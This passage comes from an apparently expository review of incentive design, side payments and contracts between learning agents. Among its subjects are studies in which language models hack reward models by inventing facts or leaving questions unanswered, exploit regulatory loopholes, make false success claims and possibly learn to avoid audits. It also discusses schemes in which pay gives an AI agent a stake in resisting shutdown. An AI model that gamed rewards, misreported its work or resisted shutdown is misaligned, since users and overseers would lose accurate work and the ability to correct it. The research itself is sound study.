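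In the model, a traveller with profile $k$ cycles with probability

$$p_k(y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(d_k+y)/\theta}}$$

where $y$ is the payment, $d_k$ is how much the traveller prefers cycling without it, and $\theta$ sets how random the choices are. Araldo and colleagues point out that earlier studies let recipients simply announce a false profile. Here, a cyclist who wants to pass for a driver has to cycle as rarely as a driver would. If the cyclist's true profile is 0 and the imitated one is $r$, imitation costs

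$$C(y) = \big(p_0(y)-p_r(y)\big)\,(d_0+y)$$

per trip, which is the drop in how often the traveller cycles times what cycling is worth to it.

Suppose a keen cyclist prefers cycling by £1, a driver prefers the car by £1, $\theta$ is 1, and the regulator offers cyclists nothing and drivers £1. The last column of the table shows the keen cyclist's average benefit compared with never cycling.

| Keen cyclist's behaviour | Regulator's guess | Payment | Cycles on | Benefit per trip |
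|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Cyclist | £0 | 73% of trips | £0.73 |
| Imitates a driver | Cyclist | £0 | 27% of trips | £0.27 |
| Imitates a driver | Driver | £1 | 50% of trips | £1.00 |
| Only claims to be a driver | Driver | £1 | 88% of trips | £1.76 |

If the cyclist only had to claim to be a driver, it would gain £1.03 per trip. Because it has to imitate one, it gains only £0.27 when the regulator takes it for a driver and loses £0.46 when the regulator doesn't. Imitation therefore pays only if the regulator makes that mistake on more than 63% of trips.

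Araldo and colleagues prove that the gain from imitation by trip $t$ is at most $R\sqrt{(t-1)D/2}$. Here $R$ is the difference in the imitator's benefit between the highest and lowest payments, and $D$ measures how much one choice can reveal about the profile. Honesty is therefore better on every trip for which

$$t < 1+\frac{2}{D}\left(\frac{C_{\min}}{R}\right)^2$$

where $C_{\min}$ is the lowest cost of imitation at any of the payments. In the example, $R$ is 0.73 and both $D$ and $C_{\min}$ are 0.46, so the guarantee covers only the first two trips.

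A smaller gap between the payments gives more lasting protection. If the regulator offered drivers £0.50, a cyclist that imitated one perfectly would get £0.57 per trip, less than the £0.73 it would get by being honest, so imitation would never earn more, however long the relationship lasted. But real drivers would cycle on only 38% of trips, compared with 50% if offered £1.

Araldo and colleagues also ran simulations based on travel records from London, with payments of £0, £0.10 and £0.90 for three profiles. The traveller lost more than they gained by imitating another profile when the regulator had to learn the profile from their choices, but gained more than they lost when the regulator believed whatever profile they claimed. Araldo and colleagues conclude that a regulator can benefit from being unsure of a traveller's profile, because the uncertainty limits what an imitator can gain.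 However, a traveller gives up less to imitate a similar profile, so uncertainty does not guarantee honesty.

The model requires the traveller to choose one profile and follow it on every trip. Araldo and colleagues rule out more elaborate plans because people have limited time and foresight, but a trained agent might learn one. It could drive until the regulator classified it as a driver, then cycle for £1 on 88% of trips until the regulator noticed the change in its record. This resembles the tactic of paying a learner and then stopping, except that here the recipient builds up a misleading record and profits while it lasts.

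### When the giver sees only choices

The giver's task is harder if the recipient doesn't yet know its own rewards. Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023), in *When the Agent Learns Too*, study a giver that sees which action a recipient takes but not what the recipient earns from it. The giver looks for the rewards that best explain the recipient's choices. If action $a$ earns the recipient $s_a$ and brings a payment of $\pi_a$, each round adds an error of

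$$\max_a\,(s_a+\pi_a)\;-\;(s_{\text{chosen}}+\pi_{\text{chosen}})$$

which is zero if the chosen action was the best one available. The giver picks the rewards with the smallest total error. It sometimes offers random payments to learn more. Otherwise, it pays what it thinks the recipient needs for the action it wants, plus a safety margin.

Dogan and colleagues prove that, over $T$ rounds, the giver's total loss compared with a fully informed giver grows only slightly faster than $T^{11/12}$. The average loss per round therefore shrinks towards zero, but halving the bound on this average takes about 4,000 times as many rounds. The proof covers many kinds of recipient, as long as their mistakes become rarer quickly enough.

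One study simulated an electricity company that pays another firm to reserve battery capacity without seeing that firm's profits. The contracts lasted up to 40,000 hours and had five or ten levels of capacity. The longer the contract, the closer the payments came to those of a fully informed company.

The method assumes that recipients choose what they believe is best for them. Dogan and colleagues acknowledge that a recipient could instead act on "pretended" rewards to extract more, and that the giver cannot prevent this. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a recipient that refuses a transfer of 1.8 but accepts 1.9 behaves exactly like one that loses 1.85 by cooperating. If the giver assumes this false cost, it predicts every choice correctly, whereas if it assumes the true cost of 1, it gets every refusal wrong. More data of the same kind would make the giver more confident in the false cost.

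The recipient doesn't have to be strategic for this to work, because its owner can lie to it. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) ask whether people gain by giving their own learning agents false information. In one example, two firms use no-regret learners to decide how much to produce. The market price is 1 minus their total output, and each unit costs 1/2 to make.

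| What the owners tell their agents | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both give the true cost of 1/2 | 1/36 | 1/36 |
| Firm 1 claims 3/8, firm 2 tells the truth | 1/32 | 1/64 |
| Both claim 2/5 | 1/50 | 1/50 |

When firm 1 understates its cost, its agent produces more, and the other agent learns to produce less. The lie works like a commitment to produce more. But when each owner chooses the best lie in response to the other's, both end up worse off than if they had both told the truth. Kolumbus and Nisan prove more generally that if a player has one action that is always best, but would get a better outcome by committing to a strategy in advance, it can gain by misinforming its agent, provided it has enough freedom in what it can report.

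Kolumbus and Nisan's games have no giver, but an owner could use the same trick, supplying its learner with a false reward function, to hold out for a larger transfer. If the owner told an ordinary learner that cooperating lowers its reward by 1.85, the learner would defect when offered 1.8 and learn to cooperate when offered 1.9, just by following its reward. A giver that inspected the learning algorithm would find nothing wrong, because the lie is in the reward function.

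### Language models that follow the letter of the rule

A recipient can also meet the terms of a payment without doing what the giver wanted. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured this in small Qwen and Llama models. They trained the models to score well with reward models, which are networks that grade answers in place of people. They measured true quality with two larger, more accurate reward models. By the end of training, between 41% and 66% of the increase in score had no matching increase in quality.

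The models learned different tricks depending on what the reward model rewarded. One reward model gave higher scores to confident detail, and the models trained on it invented facts about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests. The other gave higher scores to signs of diligence, and the models trained on it left 67% and 98% of plain factual questions unanswered, up from 10% and 21% before this training. They typically explained how to look up the answer instead.

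Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether models exploit written rules in the same way. They built 72 simulated settings, including airline ticketing and drug patents. They gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model a role, the rules and the scoring system, and asked it for a strategy. The prompt did not mention loopholes. A second model worked out the strategy's consequences and score. Each time a strategy exploited a loophole, the system added a rule to close it, and training continued.

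In 32 of the settings, Liu and colleagues used real regulations with later amendments removed. After ten rounds of training with six strategies per round, the model had found 61% of the loopholes that those amendments closed. The untrained model found 54% when sampled 60 times, so it already had most of this ability. In the 20 settings with fictional worlds, the untrained model found 61% and the trained model 52%.

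Multiplying the penalties by up to 20 delayed the model's discovery of its first loophole but had little effect on how many it found. When Liu and colleagues asked the model to check its own strategies, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative.

Liu and colleagues also planted ten types of loophole in 20 artificial settings. One type was creating problems in order to solve them, as when a hospital that earns money for each discharge sends patients home too early and then readmits them. The trained model found 52% of the planted loopholes across all ten types, but this combined figure does not show how often the model would create problems for pay.

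A recipient paid for repairs can profit by causing the faults itself. Suppose the giver pays 1.5 for each repair, a repair costs the recipient 1, and causing a fault costs it 0.2. The recipient then gains 0.3 from each fault it causes and repairs. Checking the repair does not help, because both the fault and the repair are real. The giver could instead pay for each round without a fault, or deduct 1.5 whenever a new fault appears. Either change removes the profit from causing faults, but the recipient also loses reward for faults it did not cause.

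### Verified outcomes, audits and fixed offers

Rewarding verified outcomes prevents simpler kinds of cheating, such as false claims of success. In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) proposes an incentive system for personal AI agents that keep their memory and accounts while working for the same user over long periods. The system gives an agent more computing power and wider permissions as the agent builds a record of verified success. Su compared several versions in a simulation, with 20 runs of 3,000 tasks each.

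| Scheme | Verified success | False share of claimed successes | User's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 54.4% | 33.3% | 5,269 |
| Bonus for claimed success | 54.7% | 33.3% | −3,166 |
| Bonus with basic checks | 63.2% | 14.8% | −766 |
| Full system | 81.1% | 11.5% | 6,986 |

Paying for claims cost the user a great deal and achieved almost nothing. But verification contributed little to the full system's success. When Su removed it, the false share rose only to 13.7%, and success barely changed. Most of the improvement came from giving harder tasks to stronger models and granting the permissions they needed.

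Su also ran 240 tests with two real language models. In every condition, at most 1.7% of the successes they claimed were false. Telling the models that their bonus and continued employment depended on success made no detectable difference. The tasks were short and automatically checked, and Su did not train the models on the rewards. The results therefore do not conflict with those of Liu and colleagues or Wang and colleagues, whose models learned from the scores they received.

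Su recommends combining several independent checks. If check $k$ catches a false claim with probability $s_k$, the chance that a false claim gets past all of them is

$$(1-s_1)(1-s_2)\cdots(1-s_K)$$

Three checks that each catch 60% of false claims would together miss only 6.4% of them. The share of claimed successes that are false can be much higher than this combined miss rate, which Su presents as a limit on that share. Suppose an agent succeeds at 10 of 100 tasks but claims success at all of them, because the only penalty for a false claim is losing the bonus. Checks that catch 90% of false claims would miss 9 of the 90, so 9 of the 19 successes the user pays for would be false.

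If checking everything is impractical, the giver can audit a sample. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the score of each audited answer with its true quality, minus a fine if the two were too far apart. They kept the expected fine the same and varied how often they audited. Auditing 2% of answers with severe fines was hardly better than not auditing. When they audited 20% with mild fines instead, judges preferred the model's answers about 4 percentage points more often.

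Deterrence may be only part of the reason. Frequent audits replace more of the flawed scores with accurate ones, so the model gets better training even without the fines. Rare fines are also harder to learn from because they vary more. With an expected fine of 1, the standard deviation is 7 if the giver audits 2% of answers and 2 if it audits 20%.

Wang and colleagues found that random audits worked as well, per audit, as audits aimed at suspicious answers. With targeted audits, slightly more answers than expected fell just below the audit threshold, which may be an early sign of models learning to avoid audits. Araldo and colleagues argue that a public authority should not randomise payments, because citizens would find that unacceptable. But an authority could announce fixed payments and choose at random whose claims to check.

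Audits cannot reveal that a recipient is pretending to need a larger reward, since a recipient that holds out never makes a false claim about its work. The defence is to make every recipient the same offer, but this can reduce the giver's gain. Suppose each recipient's cooperation is worth 2 to the giver. Half of the recipients need slightly more than 1 to cooperate, and half need slightly more than 1.6. A giver that offers each recipient what it needs gains about 0.7 per recipient on average. A giver that offers everyone slightly more than 1 gains about 0.5, because half of them refuse. Tailored offers become less profitable if recipients with the lower requirement start to imitate the others, and the single offer is better once more than two thirds of them do so. Under the single offer, the recipients with the higher requirement get nothing.

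### When shutdown costs the recipient its pay

Su's system also rewards long service. It holds back some pay until the agent has worked for the user for a certain time, and it bases future resources on the agent's record. An agent that expects to lose future pay if it fails a check has a reason to work well even when checks are rare or the current bonus is small. Su therefore describes a long relationship as a partial substitute for monitoring.

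But Su warns that any scheme that makes continued operation valuable to an agent also gives it something to lose from shutdown, and that a capable agent could learn to protect its position. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a recipient that gets 1.5 per round for cooperating and expects 1,000 more rounds would lose 500 if its owner replaced it, or 900 if it had held out for 1.9.

Su suggests giving new agents little authority and letting users reset an agent without its agreement, recording each reset. These measures limit what an agent can do to avoid shutdown, but shutdown would still end its future pay. Su adds that the incentive system cannot replace separate training to accept correction.

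In the simulation, removing the reward for long service changed the return on resources by only 0.1%, because the ordinary bonuses were already enough to keep the agent working. A user in that position could leave out the long-service reward, which gives the agent an extra reason to resist shutdown.

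## Contracts that the recipient can refuse

LIO's partner in the one-sided Escape Room ended up worse off than it would have been without reward transfers, and it could not decline them. One safeguard is to let recipients refuse an incentive scheme before it starts. The scheme then has to satisfy the participation constraint, meaning the recipient must expect to do at least as well by accepting it as by refusing it.

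Consent matters for efficiency too. When players can promise each other payments without anyone's agreement, they sometimes use the promises to break up cooperation.

### Why promises alone can fail

Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, studied players who make binding promises before they act. Each player announces what it will pay the others for each possible outcome, and nobody can refuse the money. Jackson and Wilkie showed that the players don't always reach the highest total reward, even though they know everything about the game and negotiating is free.

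In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if each player promises the other a transfer of 1 for cooperating, cooperating no longer lowers a player's own reward, and mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. But the players also choose which promises to make, and one of them may gain by making a different promise. Yamada (2003), in *Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments*, uses a version in which a lone defector gains more.

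| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| Player 1 defects | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose each player plans to promise 2 for the other's cooperation, which is just enough to support mutual cooperation. Player 1 can do better by promising instead to hand back anything it receives for cooperating, and to pay 1.5 if it defects while player 2 cooperates. Defecting is now better for player 1 whatever player 2 does, because it gets 2.5 instead of 2 if player 2 cooperates and 0 instead of −1 if player 2 defects. Player 2 can see this and does best by cooperating, which leaves it with 0.5 and player 1 with 2.5.

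Either player could get almost 3 by paying barely more than 1 instead of 1.5. Mutual cooperation produces only 4 in total, so however the players divide it, at least one of them gets no more than 2 and would rather change its promises.

In the dilemma used from the start, this manoeuvre gains nothing. A lone defector gets 0 and has to pay its partner at least 1, so it ends up with at most −1, the same as from mutual cooperation. Cooperation can therefore survive, but with no margin. If a lone defector got 0.5 instead of 0, each player could secure almost −0.5 and cooperation would fail. Tewolde and colleagues write that unilateral side payments "will not achieve cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma", which is true for Yamada's payoffs but not in general.

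A promised payment can do damage even if nobody ever has to make it. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) illustrates this with Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each chooses whether to swerve.

| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 swerves | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Player 1 goes straight | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

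The best total is 3, when player 1 swerves and player 2 goes straight, and this outcome is already an equilibrium. But player 1 can promise to pay player 2 a reward of 20 only in that outcome. Swerving would then leave player 1 with −19 if player 2 went straight, which is worse than a crash, so player 1 will certainly go straight. Player 2 has to swerve and gets 0. Player 2 would gladly have refused the promised reward, because its only effect is to commit player 1 to going straight.

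### What a refusal has to be able to do

Yamada added a right of refusal to Jackson and Wilkie's model and found that the outcome depends on the details. In one version, players announce their offers and acceptances at the same time, so each must decide which payments to accept before seeing the other's offers. Cooperation still fails with Yamada's payoffs. Player 1 refuses the reward for cooperating, which works just as well as handing it back, and offers 1.5 as before. Player 2 has already agreed to accept payments when player 1 defects, because those payments were supposed to deter player 1 from defecting.

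The result changes if acceptance can depend on the offers. Each player can then announce that it will accept only if the other makes the planned offer. With two players, this can support any outcome with the highest total reward, provided each player gets at least as much as in some equilibrium of the original game. For larger groups, Yamada proves a similar result by also letting the payments depend on whether everyone accepted.

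Geffner and colleagues consider a simpler rule, in which the players vote on whether to keep the promises once all of them are public. A single vote against cancels every promise, and the players then play the original game. One of their examples shows why a recipient needs this vote.

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays A | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 plays B | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

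Without payments, both players choose A and get 0. If both played B, they would get 7 in total, but player 2 would get −3. If player 1 promises player 2 just over 1 for playing B, player 2 gets slightly more than the −2 it would get by playing A against B. If both expect B, neither then has a reason to switch, and player 2 ends up about 2 below where it started. With a vote, player 1 has to promise at least 3, or player 2 will cancel the deal. Changing a recipient's action can therefore take a much smaller payment than getting its consent.

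Geffner and colleagues doubt that players will usually have the power to cancel one another's binding promises, so they propose that players instead make promises in small steps, with a cap on how much each can promise per step. Any player can end the process after a step, but promises already made stay in force. In the example, with a cap of 1, player 1 adds 1 to its promise in each of six steps, which brings the rewards for playing B to 4 and 3. If anyone departs from the plan, the players stop making promises and both play A. This threat stays credible throughout because no single step is large enough to make A a bad reply to A.

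This procedure can provably reach nearly every outcome that a vote can, but the proof establishes only that a good equilibrium exists. Players might still disagree about how to split the gain, or end up in a worse equilibrium. That equilibrium cannot be much worse than an equilibrium of the original game, because anyone can stop after the first small promises.

### One contract, accepted or refused as a whole

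In *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), the paper that became *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen and colleagues made reward transfers between learning agents depend on the agents' consent. One agent proposes a contract that specifies how much reward will move between the agents in each situation, and the others accept or veto it. If they all accept, the agents play the game with the transfers in force, and nobody can withdraw. If anyone vetoes, they play the original game. The transfers always add up to zero, so any reward that one agent gains through the contract comes from the others.

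In the paper's example, a contract for the Prisoner's Dilemma transfers 1.5 units of reward from a player who defects to the other player. If both defect, the transfers cancel.

| | Recipient cooperates | Recipient defects |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer cooperates | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Proposer defects | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating is now better by 0.5 whatever the other player does. Any fine above 1 would work, since a player gains 1 by defecting in the original game. Both players end up with −1 if they sign and −2 if they don't, so both want to sign.

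The players could set the same fines through separate promises, each to pay 1.5 if it defects. But then either player could drop its own promise while the other's stayed in force. A contract whose fines apply either to both players or to neither removes that option.

### Why the proposer wants the highest total

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts maximises the agents' total reward. Subgame perfection again rules out empty threats, including threats about what an agent will do after a veto. The theorem assumes that the agents observe the game fully and that the proposer can choose from a rich enough set of contracts.

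In the proof, a self-interested proposer looks for the contract that gives the two players the highest total reward, because it keeps everything above what the recipient could get by refusing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the recipient can get −2 by refusing, so the proposer has to leave it at least that much. Mutual cooperation produces a total of −2, which lets the proposer keep 0. If only one player cooperates, the total is −3 and the proposer would be left with −1.

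A proposer can get there by adding a signing fee of 1 to the fine of 1.5.

| | Recipient cooperates | Recipient defects |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer cooperates | 0, −2 | −0.5, −2.5 |
| Proposer defects | −0.5, −2.5 | −1, −3 |

The fee does not depend on what anyone does, so cooperating is still better by 0.5 for both players. The recipient gets −2 whether it signs or refuses. If it refused, the proposer could cut the fee to 0.99 and make signing strictly better. The recipient must therefore accept in equilibrium, because otherwise the proposer could always raise an acceptable fee slightly without losing the recipient's signature, and would have no best offer.

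A giver that could only transfer reward to the recipient could get at most −1 in this game. The proposer does better because the contract also binds the proposer to cooperate, which makes it worthwhile to give the recipient reward in exchange for signing.

This argument extends easily to several recipients if they answer one after another. If they vote at the same time, each might refuse only because it expects another to refuse, which would make its own vote irrelevant.

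The conditions about observation and rich contracts exist because the proposer must be able to penalise any departure from the best plan. In longer games, that may require a separate fine for each of many actions in a huge number of situations. *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024), the journal version of the work, shows that richer sets of contracts lead to higher total reward even when agents observe only part of the game. A richer set also gives the agents more to explore, so its designer must balance the best possible outcome against how hard it is to find.

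### Dividing the gain more evenly

The step that makes the proof work is also why the proposer takes the whole gain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the proposer ends up 2 above the baseline and the recipient gains nothing. This just meets the participation constraint, so a veto alone cannot produce a fairer split.

One remedy is to choose the proposer at random each time. Two players then average −1 each, although each contract is still as lopsided as before. The agents would need to meet often for this to help, and a recipient that meets a proposer only once could still gain nothing.

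A designer could also allow only contracts whose sole term is a fine for defecting. The proposer then cannot charge a signing fee, and both players get −1. This works because the game is symmetric. In a game where one player bears most of the burden of cooperating, the same restriction might rule out the payment that would persuade that player to sign.

Geffner and colleagues suggest that players agree on a default division in case they cannot settle on one, such as an equal split of the gain or a split in proportion to what each would have earned without a deal. Competition between proposals could have a similar effect. If both players can propose a contract and the group votes, a proposal that gives its proposer 0 and the other player −2 should lose to one that gives each player −1.

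### Training agents to judge a contract

The theorem assumes that agents know what a contract is worth, but a learner can only find this out from experience. Suppose both players cooperate half the time, whether or not they have signed. Each then averages −1.5 with or without the contract, because its fine of 1.5 only moves reward between them. The contract looks worthless until the players learn to behave differently under it. With a signing fee of 0.99, the recipient's average falls to −2.49, so the recipient would learn to refuse a contract that would eventually leave it slightly better off than mutual defection.

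Haupt and colleagues address this problem by splitting training into two stages. In the first stage of their method, MOCA (multi-objective contract augmentation learning), the agents learn how to play under randomly drawn contracts, whether or not they would have accepted them. In the second, their behaviour in the game stays fixed while they learn which contracts to propose and accept, so each accepted contract leads to a realistic outcome.

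They tested contracts in single-move games and in simulations of traffic, pollution and a shared resource. In Harvest, for example, the contract fines an agent for picking an apple where few other apples remain and divides the fine among the other agents. In Cleanup, the other agents pay whoever removes waste. The designers wrote these terms in advance, and the agents negotiated only the size of the payment.

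In groups of 2, 4 and 8 agents, MOCA generally led to a higher total reward than gifting, which cannot bind anyone in advance. The comparison is useful because both methods use funded transfers. Some of MOCA's advantage may come from the contract designers having already worked out which behaviour causes the dilemma, which agents that make gifts have to discover for themselves.

### Where a veto gives no protection

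A veto protects a recipient only as well as the recipient can predict its own behavior after signing. Suppose a defecting giver offers to transfer 1.5 for cooperation in each of 600 rounds, followed by 900 rounds without transfers. A recipient that expects to stop cooperating when the transfers stop values this contract at 300 and signs. If it learns so slowly that it keeps cooperating to the end, it loses 900 in the rounds without transfers and finishes 600 below the baseline. To break even, it would have to stop cooperating within 300 rounds of the last transfer.

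A right to cancel later would not help this recipient, because by then it would cooperate even without the contract. Instead, the recipient's owner could save a copy of its policy before the contract starts and restore it when the reward transfers end.

A proposer may also be able to make refusal worse for the recipient than what it had before. Suppose two players have been playing tit-for-tat and getting −1 each. One announces that it will always defect unless the other signs a contract that leaves the signer with −1.9. Refusing would lead to mutual defection and a payoff of −2, so the other player signs. It has accepted freely, but it is 0.9 worse off than before. The test for exploitation is still whether the recipient does worse than the no-transfer baseline, even when accepting is better than refusing.

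A recipient can also use its veto against an honest proposer. A recipient that pretends it could get −1.5 elsewhere will refuse any contract that offers it less, much like the recipient that held out for 1.9. If the proposer believes the claim, the recipient gets an extra 0.5.

A veto also does not protect the recipient's task. A robot that decides by expected reward would accept PIMbot's fake incentives, even though they reward it for staying in the room. The robot's owner, who wants it to escape, would need a separate veto. People outside a contract have no veto either, and Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation among agents can amount to collusion that makes society as a whole worse off, as when sellers agree to keep prices high.

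### Language models that write their own contracts

In *CoopEval*, each model proposed its own contract, and the models then voted for all the proposals they approved of. The proposal with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. Each model could still accept or reject the winning contract before choosing its action.

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points and tried every combination of models three times in each game. The table compares contracts with the other ways of supporting cooperation that they tested. Scores again run from 0 (universal selfishness) to 1 (full cooperation).

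| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Changing partners, with records of past play | 0.23–0.32 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 |
| A mediator that acts for those who delegate to it | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.80 |

The theory does not predict this ranking. Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts, mediators, repeated play and sufficiently detailed reputation records can all support full cooperation. But under these rules, it is also an equilibrium for everyone to reject the contract and defect, because a player that expects the others to reject it gains nothing by accepting.

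The models usually agreed on a contract. In most of the games, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70–90% of the time, and all the players then accepted the winning proposal even more often, so one good proposal was usually enough to reach agreement. In the Public Goods game, where players decide whether to contribute to a shared pot, 94% of proposals made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did, compared with 81% in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

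The models found the Trust game harder because the two players have different roles and payoffs. For most models, only 50–67% of proposals would have made cooperation an equilibrium in that game, compared with 83% for Claude. Despite its better proposals, Claude averaged only 0.56 across the four games with contracts, well below the group average, partly because it was sometimes too generous to models that defected.

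Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users repeatedly switching to the models that earned most. Under contracts, the population then reached almost full cooperation because the models that occasionally defected became less common. But in Stag Hunt, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B failed to solve the problem with contracts, although they solved it with every other arrangement. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models to reason about.

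### When one side doesn't need the deal

The games in *CoopEval* have few actions, so a contract can list them all. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues set a harder test in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*. In CT-Bench, their benchmark, two players cross a four-by-four board of coloured squares, and each step uses up a chip that matches the square's colour. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips for neutral squares. A player that reaches the goal scores 20 plus 5 for every chip left over, and one that doesn't scores nothing.

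The benchmark has 80 boards. On 20 of them, each player can reach the goal alone, and on another 20, each needs the other's chips. On the remaining 40, the red player can reach the goal alone, but the blue player needs help. Six models played, each against a copy of itself: GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, and two Qwen 3 models with 235 billion and 30 billion parameters.

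In the main version, players could promise to pay for each other's moves and then break the promise. Without contracts, they broke about a third of these promises on average, and the rate ranged from 1% for Haiku to 94% for the smaller Qwen model. Players could also negotiate one of three kinds of contract before moving. The first listed the squares each player would pay for, and a program enforced it. The second set out the same kind of agreement in ordinary language, and a judge model decided at each move whether it applied. The third transferred up to 20 points from a player that reached the goal to its partner.

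| Contract | Joint reward, share of maximum | Both players finish | Both do better than alone (asymmetric boards) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 60% | 0% |
| Squares, enforced by program | 89% | 79% | 6% |
| Squares, in ordinary language | 75% | 57% | 9% |
| Points | 78% | 62% | 10% |

The program-enforced contract helped some models much more than others. It raised the larger Qwen model's joint reward from 66% to 90% of the maximum, but Maverick was already at 97% without a contract.

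The last column is the closest to a test of the participation constraint, and the results are poor. On an asymmetric board, the red player can score 70 alone and the blue player nothing. If blue needs two red chips and red provides them, red finishes with 60 and blue with 80. If blue then transfers 15 points to red, red has 75 and blue has 65, so both do better than they would alone. Deals like this were available, but the models rarely found them.

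The contracts for squares mostly helped the weaker player. With program enforcement, the blue player's average score on asymmetric boards rose by 68%, while the red player's did not change significantly. In nearly half of these contracts, each side paid for the same number of squares, although only one side needed the help. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the stronger player could have profited only by working out the terms and a new route at the same time, and that the models defaulted to even splits instead.

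Points are easier to bargain over, and contracts for points were much less even. On 39% of asymmetric boards, only one player was due to receive any points from the other. Red players that made take-it-or-leave-it offers secured a net 7.4 points on average. The red player always opened the negotiation, and it got about 60% of the negotiated points even when the board favored neither player. This is a milder form of the proposer's advantage in the theorem, where the proposer takes everything.

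Hiding information reduced the stronger player's advantage. When GPT-4.1 could see the other player's position, chips and best route, the red player negotiated a net 12.9 points on asymmetric boards, compared with 5.1 when neither player could see this information. The red player can demand more when it knows how badly the other needs its help, so a weaker agent may have good reason to keep its fallback private.

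The ordinary-language contracts show that agents can consent to terms that hurt them both. The models accepted these contracts 87% of the time, but on boards where each player needed the other, both reached the goal in only 46% of games, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with program enforcement. The contracts covered about as many squares as the program-enforced ones, usually slightly fewer than the players needed. But with an ordinary-language contract, the players proposed only 1.4 further deals per game instead of 3.0, and when they turned one down, they usually said the contract already covered them.

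## A giver whose objective includes fairness

A recipient that can refuse a contract has some protection against loss, but the proposer can still keep the whole gain. Another safeguard is to change the giver's objective. In *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types*, Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) trained a giver that loses reward when wealth, including its own, is unequally distributed.

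In the model, one giver has several recipients working for it. Some are more able than others, but the giver cannot see which. At each step it offers them all the same linear contract, which pays each recipient a share $\alpha$ of what it produces. A recipient that produces $q_i$ nets $\alpha q_i - c$, where $c$ is a fixed cost of acting, and one that refuses gets nothing. The giver keeps $(1-\alpha)S$, where $S$ is the total production of the recipients that accept. The share can raise this total only by changing what the recipients do; otherwise it only determines how the total is divided.

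### Why the giver must learn more slowly

The recipients see the share before they act, so a giver can learn within an episode that low offers lead to refusals. But recipients early in training don't yet refuse bad offers, so a giver that adapted fully to them would cut the share to zero at once. The recipients would then learn to refuse, and production would stop. Tłuczek and colleagues therefore gave the giver a much lower learning rate than the recipients, so that the recipients learn which offers to refuse before the giver's offers change much. Central designers use two speeds of learning for a similar reason.

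### The share that equalises wealth

With a penalty for inequality, the giver tries to maximise

$$(1-\alpha)S - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(w)$$

at each step, where $\mathrm{Var}(w)$ is the variance of everyone's accumulated wealth and $\lambda$ sets how much inequality matters. Each player's wealth changes in a straight line as $\alpha$ changes, so the variance is a quadratic, $A\alpha^2 + B\alpha + C$. With $n$ recipients,

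$$A = \frac{S^2+\sum_i q_i^2}{n+1}, \qquad B = \frac{2}{n+1}\Big[-S(w_p+S)+\sum_i q_i(w_i-c)\Big]$$

where $w_p$ and $w_i$ are the wealth of the giver and of recipient $i$ before the step. The slope of the variance is $2A\alpha + B$, so the variance is smallest at $\alpha = -B/(2A)$. The slope of the whole objective is $-S - \lambda(2A\alpha + B)$, which is zero at

$$\alpha^* = -\frac{B}{2A} - \frac{S}{2A\lambda}$$

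The giver therefore starts from the most equal share and subtracts something for itself, and it subtracts less when $\lambda$ is large. (If the result is below 0 or above 1, the giver uses the nearest allowed share.)

Suppose two equal recipients each produce 1, nobody has wealth yet, and acting costs nothing. Then $S = 2$, $A = 2$ and $B = -8/3$, so the most equal share is 2/3 and the giver subtracts $1/(2\lambda)$ from it.

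| Weight on equality $\lambda$ | Share | Each recipient gets | Giver gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 1.17 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| No limit | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A weight of 1 has more effect in a longer game than it seems to have here, where it looks almost useless, because the penalty applies to accumulated wealth. After the first step, the giver is 1.5 ahead of each recipient. From the second step on, the formula gives a share of exactly 2/3, so the lead stays at 1.5. After 20 steps, the giver has 14.3 and each recipient has 12.8.

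The effect of the weight also depends on the units of reward. If each recipient produced 10 instead of 1, a weight of 1 would give a first share of 0.62 rather than 0.17, because variance grows with the square of the rewards and profit does not. A designer would have to reset $\lambda$ whenever the scale of the rewards changed.

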